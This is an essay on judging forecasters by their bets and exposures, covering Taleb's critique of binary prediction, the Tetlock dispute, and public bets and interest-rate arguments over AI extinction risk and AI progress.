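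The puts are a simplification. In *The Big Short* (2010), Michael Lewis writes that Morgan Stanley's traders bought insurance on about $2 billion of risky mortgage bonds and covered the premiums by selling insurance on about $16 billion of supposedly safe ones. As with the puts, they would gain if the trouble stayed small and lose a huge amount if it spread.

Taleb's working paper calls Morgan Stanley's position a "binary hedge", which seems wrong. A real binary bet on falling house prices would have paid out, and it could never have lost more than the stake. Morgan Stanley's loss came from the open-ended part of its position. The case shows that a forecaster can be right and still lose money, which is a different criticism from saying that binary bets are dangerous.

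A second example in the 2020 paper makes the same point with simpler arithmetic. XIV, an exchange-traded note that profited from calm markets, went bust in February 2018. Taleb imagines a fund that earns $1-x^2$ each day, where $x$ is the size of that day's market move, and that correctly forecasts an average move below 1. If the market moves by 1 on five days of a week and doesn't move on the other two, the fund makes 2. If the market doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5, the fund loses 18, even though the average move is 0.71 in both weeks and the forecast is correct.

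### Why a good record can mislead

Taleb and Sandis, who advise listeners to judge forecasters by their portfolios, add that forecasters with nothing at stake have a reason to predict likely events of little consequence. Jon illustrates this with a game that pays $1 in 99 rounds out of 100 and costs $1,000 in the other. A pundit who predicts "no disaster" before every round will be right 99% of the time, but anyone who bets on the pundit's advice will lose $901 over a typical hundred rounds.

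The person on the other side of the game is wrong 99 times out of 100 and still comes out $901 ahead, because her rare win is so large. But she needs enough money to cover her losses until that win comes. There is about a 5% chance that no disaster arrives in 300 rounds, which would leave her down $300.

Serious forecasting tournaments generally use the Brier score rather than a count of correct calls. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 1% chance of disaster gets her best expected score by saying 1%, so the rule doesn't reward false certainty. But it ignores the size of the event. If she gives a war a 1% chance and it breaks out, her score is 0.98, close to the worst possible, whether the war kills a thousand people or twenty million.

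### The dispute with Tetlock

The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the team that won the best-known of these tournaments, which US intelligence agencies sponsored, and he popularized the term "superforecaster" for the team's best forecasters. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) argue that most real exposures have varying payoffs, which binary bets capture poorly. In the extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, they note that a few observers saw that the great powers might fight before the First World War, but virtually nobody foresaw twenty million deaths.

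The two later disagreed about what this implies. In 2022 Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were never meant to assess such risks. The US intelligence agencies had wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that were roughly 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, Tetlock's teams had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of their competitors, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

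They also argue that probability estimates and protection against extremes complement each other. Nobody can guard against every imaginable catastrophe, so people must judge, at least tacitly, how likely each one is before deciding which to take seriously. Otherwise, they say, a frightening enough story could be used to block any technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasting also allows caution with fewer false alarms. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, against 31% for ordinary forecasters.

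Taleb and colleagues answer that skill at estimating the probability of crossing a threshold "provides no information" about the expected loss beyond it. They ask what difference it would make to anybody if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. They also deny that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary and say it claimed the exact opposite.

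"No information" is too strong, as Taleb's own formula shows. With $\alpha$ fixed, the expected loss beyond a threshold is proportional to the probability of passing it. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in 2019 if the CIA's warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Those warnings would have made the expected loss ten times larger, unless they also changed the likely severity. But the shape of the tail can matter more than a small refinement to the probability. Raising the probability from 15% to 17% increases the expected loss by 13%, while lowering $\alpha$ from 1.16 to 1.10 raises the ratio from about 7 to 11, an increase of about half.

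For pandemics and wars, Taleb and colleagues put $\alpha$ below 1, where the formula breaks down and the theoretical average is infinite. The real average is finite, because a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, but it depends mostly on the worst cases, for which there is the least evidence. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasters are any good at predicting such extreme events, and that their advantage may shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

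The exchange also raised a problem for the principle about portfolios. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about how well his own strategies for hedging extreme risks had performed. Taleb and colleagues called the request unscientific, since a single track record proves very little, and said that qualified investors could see the figures anyway. They then asked why superforecasters, if they are so good, aren't "so rich." But if a single track record proves very little, a forecaster's wealth should also be weak evidence of skill.

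### A ladder of bets

Many decisions depend on yes-or-no events, for which binary bets are appropriate. Taleb's examples include who wins an election, whether a single patient survives and whether a particular customer buys something.

When the size of a loss matters, a person can make several bets instead of one. They could bet separately on whether losses will pass $1 billion, $2 billion, $5 billion and so on, and each bet would reveal one probability. The second part of the formula for $I_1$ adds up these probabilities, so several bets recover some of the information that a single bet misses. Tetlock and colleagues also accept the need to elicit whole probability distributions for extremes.

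Taleb replies in a footnote that copying an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of bets, and that this would turn a prediction market into a financial market. How much a finite series misses depends on how heavy the tail is. At $\alpha=3$, closely spaced bets from $1 billion to $10 billion miss only about a third of 1% of the expected loss beyond $1 billion. At $\alpha=1.16$, they miss 60%, and extending them to $1 trillion still misses 29%.

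This is a serious problem for someone using the bets as insurance, but less so for someone who only wants to know what another person believes. A dozen honest probabilities describe a belief far better than one, even if they don't describe what lies above the top of the ladder.

### Reading a belief back from an exposure

Suppose three people hold the same short position. One is Taleb's trader, who thinks the market will probably rise. Another is 80% sure that it will fall. The third has no opinion about the market, but she owns shares in her employer that she isn't allowed to sell, and she has shorted the market to offset part of that risk. An onlooker who saw only the position would take all three for pessimists. Probability, size of loss and hedging can all affect the position, and the onlooker can't work out from it how much each one contributed.

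The same problem affects Cowen's suggestion that portfolios are people's real bets, and Taleb and Sandis's advice about forecasters. An economist who predicts that shares will fall but keeps her savings in them may be insincere, or she may see a 60% chance of a 10% fall and a 40% chance of a 30% rise. In that case she expects to gain 6% on average and is right to keep her shares. Her portfolio shows that a fall would hurt her, which is worth knowing before taking her advice. But a listener would have to ask her, or offer her a bet, to find out how likely she thinks a fall is.

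## The demand that forecasters of AI catastrophe bet

Some AI researchers and campaigners think advanced AI could kill everyone, perhaps within a few years, and sceptics often tell them to bet money on it. But an ordinary bet pays out after the event, and nobody would be left to collect after extinction. A pessimist who takes an even $100 bet on extinction loses $100 if humanity survives and gains nothing if it doesn't. She should refuse the bet however sure she is, so her refusal isn't evidence of how confident she is.

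The end-of-the-world bet avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. If humanity dies out, the pessimist has already had the use of the money. If humanity survives to an agreed date, she pays back a larger sum.

### Three bets

Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Caplan reported on Econlib that he paid Yudkowsky $100, and that Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive.

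The second bet was much larger. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical of AI risk, looked for someone very worried about it and found Greg Colbourn, who expected human-level AI within five years and put the chance of doom after that at about 90%. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or a charity of Grilo's choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028.

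Colbourn has since bet against Caplan too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Caplan points out that he will double his money in under four years, whereas the first bet took more than a decade.

### What the terms imply

In all three bets the pessimist receives one unit of money and owes two if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, she gains on average if she thinks the chance of doom is above 50%. But money in hand can earn a return. At 5% a year above inflation, which Grilo takes from the long-run record of global shares, Colbourn would need to set aside only about €16,700 to have €20,000 after the 3.67 years of the bet. If $p$ is the chance of doom, $r$ the real return and $t$ the number of years, the pessimist gains when

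$$p>1-\frac{(1+r)^t}{2}$$

This comes to about 40% for the Grilo bet, but only about 6% for Yudkowsky's bet, which runs for 13 years. Caplan saw the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030 anyway.

The same arithmetic limits what we can infer from the bet about Grilo's beliefs. He puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, but to come out ahead he only needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of doom and fully trusted Colbourn to repay could have made the same bet.

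The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 post how such a bet differs from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. As a loan, the Grilo bet costs Colbourn about 21% a year above inflation. If a bank lent him €10,000 at 10% above inflation, he would owe about €14,200 in January 2028 instead of €20,000, and he would owe nothing in either case if everyone were dead. That loan would be better for him at any probability of doom. Zach Stein-Perlman made essentially this argument in the comments and concluded that Colbourn had made a bad bet.

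Colbourn replied that he mainly wanted to signal how seriously he took the risk, which a private loan would not do. He also said he couldn't get a bank loan because he has no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose the collateral. Those rates are lower than 21%, though a loan that ties up his assets isn't equivalent to one backed only by his word.

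His answer about signalling invites a different objection. One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to present a bet as a judgement about the world when they expect publicity for their cause to make up for a financial loss. The amounts make this worry realistic. Someone who took Colbourn's side of the bet and gave extinction no chance would expect to lose only about €6,700 in today's money. In return, PauseAI would have €10,000 and a long public argument about AI risk, which is more attention than many campaigns get for a larger sum.

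Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. But if investments double in real terms over the period, the formula gives a break-even probability of zero, so on his own expectations the bet would make financial sense even if there were no chance of doom.

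His offer to bet is better evidence of his sincerity. He said he would bet up to $250,000, selling a rental house if necessary, and would rather bet against an "e/acc", someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible, than against someone who shared his worries. That is a lot to risk for publicity, although offering to bet is less risky than betting.

### Would sincere pessimists borrow?

Caplan (2026) has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks anyone who took the view seriously obviously would. The logic is sound within limits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, economists who wrote about AI and interest rates in early 2023, give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. At zero interest, she repays $5 on average for a $10 loan, so she should want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%.

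How much someone who fears doom should borrow depends on how likely she thinks it is. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and spends all of it. She can borrow now at 10% a year above inflation and, if the world survives, repay the loan after four years out of the following four years' income. Interest would come to 46%, so borrowing to spend more makes sense only if she puts the chance of doom within four years above 32%. If a 1% increase in spending matters equally to her however much she already spends, the best amount to borrow is about $24,000 at a 50% chance of doom and $106,000 at 90%. At 90%, she would have only $45,000 to live on for the second four years if the world survived.

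Caplan's test could expose insincerity in someone who claims to be nearly certain of doom by 2030 and can find a willing lender. It doesn't work on someone who fears a 20% chance by then, or a 60% chance by 2050. The calculation also leaves out any shame or distress at going broke. Colbourn said that even at a 90% chance of doom he would object to running up debts he didn't intend to repay, because he thinks AI risk comes from grabbing short-term gains at everyone else's expense.

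Extra money also helps pessimists only if they spend it before the disaster, and those with savings can spend those first without paying interest. Many pessimists would also rather prevent the disaster than enjoy themselves before it. Colbourn thinks €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 will do far more good than €20,000 in 2028, which is a reason to borrow money to donate.

A better place to look might be ordinary saving. Chow and colleagues cite research on people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60. Those who learn about it early are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People evidently do plan differently when they expect to die sooner, so a pessimist who expects doom within ten years and still pays the maximum into a pension has something to explain.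 (She may just think she will need it if she is wrong.)

### Betting against the bond market

Chow and colleagues also suggest a bet that needs no willing Caplan. A standard equation in economics gives the real interest rate as

$$r=\rho+\sigma g$$

where $\rho$ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead, $g$ is expected growth, and $\sigma$ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. If investors expected AI to kill them, they would see less reason to save. If they expected it to make them rich, they would also see less reason to save. Either way lenders would become scarce and interest rates would rise.

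At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. In the economists' model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have raised it by 13 percentage points. They concluded that either such forecasts or the market was wrong. They also concluded that anyone who believed the forecasts should borrow or bet against long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. At least one AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, had written publicly about doing so.

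Selling bonds short pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden takeover would leave no such time, though they think a pessimist must believe a rather specific story to use this excuse. The trade also has little to do with extinction in particular, since someone who expects AI to bring paradise could make it too. In Chow and colleagues' baseline model, raising the chance that transformative AI is hostile from 0% to 100% raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

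The trade has done well so far. By August 2026 the 30-year real rate was about 3%, near an 18-year high, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). A fund of long inflation-linked bonds loses roughly 20% of its value for each percentage point that real rates rise, so the rise would have earned someone who had shorted such a fund about 28%, before the cost of holding the position. Rates have stayed high since, and the ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

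That profit is poor evidence that investors now expect an AI catastrophe or boom. The analysts Robertson quotes mostly attribute the rise in long-term yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. One week is limited evidence, but it counts against the view that expectations about AI caused the rise. Halperin, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), still thought in March that the 30-year rate, then 2.75%, was within historical norms and nothing like the rate implied by what people in San Francisco expect from AI.

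Newer research makes even the direction of the effect uncertain. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around them, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. The simple theory implies that investors lowered their expectations of growth or of some extreme outcome, which seems an odd response to faster progress. Caleb Maresca offers another explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, which allows for differences between households, AI can raise growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. A pessimist who has read this research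 can therefore sincerely expect catastrophe without betting on bonds.

### Bets on nearer milestones

Bets on what AI will do in the next few years avoid most of these problems, because both sides expect to be alive to settle them. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought their colleagues were too alarmed about imminent dangerous AI, offered even odds in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that AI would pass no more than one of a list of milestones by 1 January 2026. The milestones included a score above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems and a robot that could unload a dishwasher at near-human speed. They also offered a version running to 2030, and two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the first deadline.

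The bet worked as a test of beliefs about the pace of progress, and the losers publicly changed their minds. But someone can expect AI to master mathematics without expecting a catastrophe. Barnett himself saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects. The result supports the claim that powerful AI could come soon, which is one step in the argument for extinction risk, but it doesn't show whether people could control such AI.

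Remmelt and Marcus, two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, have bet on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt gets $25,000 if at least two of three conditions are met, and otherwise pays $5,000. The conditions are that OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, that Anthropic's is below $400 million in either year, and that the chipmaker Nvidia has a quarter with less than $8.5 billion in data-centre revenue. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%. With under a month left, Remmelt will almost certainly lose. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the other two companies are also far above their thresholds.

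A crash might have delayed dangerous AI, but the lack of one is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Remmelt called the bet a hedge, and planned to spend any winnings on organising communities against weakened AI companies.

Grilo's bet with the superforecaster David Manheim is still open. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo (2025) says he will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and that otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even if the probability of exceeding 8% is one third. That now looks high, because HRD America reported a rate of 4.0% for November 2026, and Morningstar forecasts an average of 4.6% for 2027 in *What’s ahead in 2027 and beyond for the US*.

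Manheim bet partly because of AI, but he also expected trouble from US economic policy and a growing risk of recession, so he could win without AI taking anyone's job. He thought the odds were close to fair and mainly wanted his views on record, which led another commenter, Dan Keys, to complain that bets teach onlookers more when both sides expect a substantial profit. The bet was also about mass unemployment rather than extinction, and a pessimist might even expect AI to take over before employers could lay many people off.

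The largest and newest of these bets dates from August 2026, when the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The stakes imply a 20% probability, but someone who expects fast growth might reasonably want better odds, since the winnings would arrive when everyone was already much richer. The bet gives someone who expects sudden extinction no reason to take either side.

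### Giving things up without a bet

Some people have staked more on their beliefs about AI risk than any of these bets involve. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, and expected to lose his vested shares as a result. Kevin Roose of the New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million, most of what Kokotajlo owned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and he kept the shares.

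Kokotajlo didn't know about the later reprieve when he refused, so it doesn't weaken the evidence. He gained freedom to speak and, as it turned out, a lot of credibility. His choice most directly supports the claim that he cared more about being able to criticise OpenAI than about the money. Roose also reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The refusal is consistent with that estimate, because shares are worth less to someone who doubts there will be a future to spend the money in. But it is also consistent with an estimate of 10%, and an employee who merely hated gag clauses might have done the same.

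In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, while Reichstadter continued for about a month. They risked their health and gained press coverage, but did not get the commitments they wanted from the companies. Their fear is hard to doubt, but the decision to start a hunger strike depends on whether the striker thinks protest works as well as on how likely he thinks disaster is.

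Companies make sacrifices too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic gives up some of its lead over competitors but gains time to fix problems and a better hearing for legislation, proposed in the same essay, that would also slow its rivals. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called that plan "regulatory capture".

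Even if the motive is entirely sincere, Anthropic wouldn't need to be very afraid to accept a six-week delay. A delay that cost it 1% of its value would be worthwhile on purely selfish grounds if it cut the chance of a ruinous accident by at least one percentage point. The benefit to everyone else may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

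AI developers and their families would die with everyone else in an extinction, but this doesn't show that the developers think their work is safe. Under Taleb's rule, they do bear a share of the harm. But extinction would kill both the people who warned about it and the people who dismissed the warnings, whatever any of them had done, so exposure to it can't show who believes in it. A developer who thinks rivals would build the same system anyway may also see little safety in stopping.

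The profits, however, go mostly to a few people. Suppose a founder and a bystander both think that a new system adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The founder would make a billion dollars from it, and the bystander would save an hour a week. The founder may well go ahead where the bystander would refuse, even though they agree about the danger.
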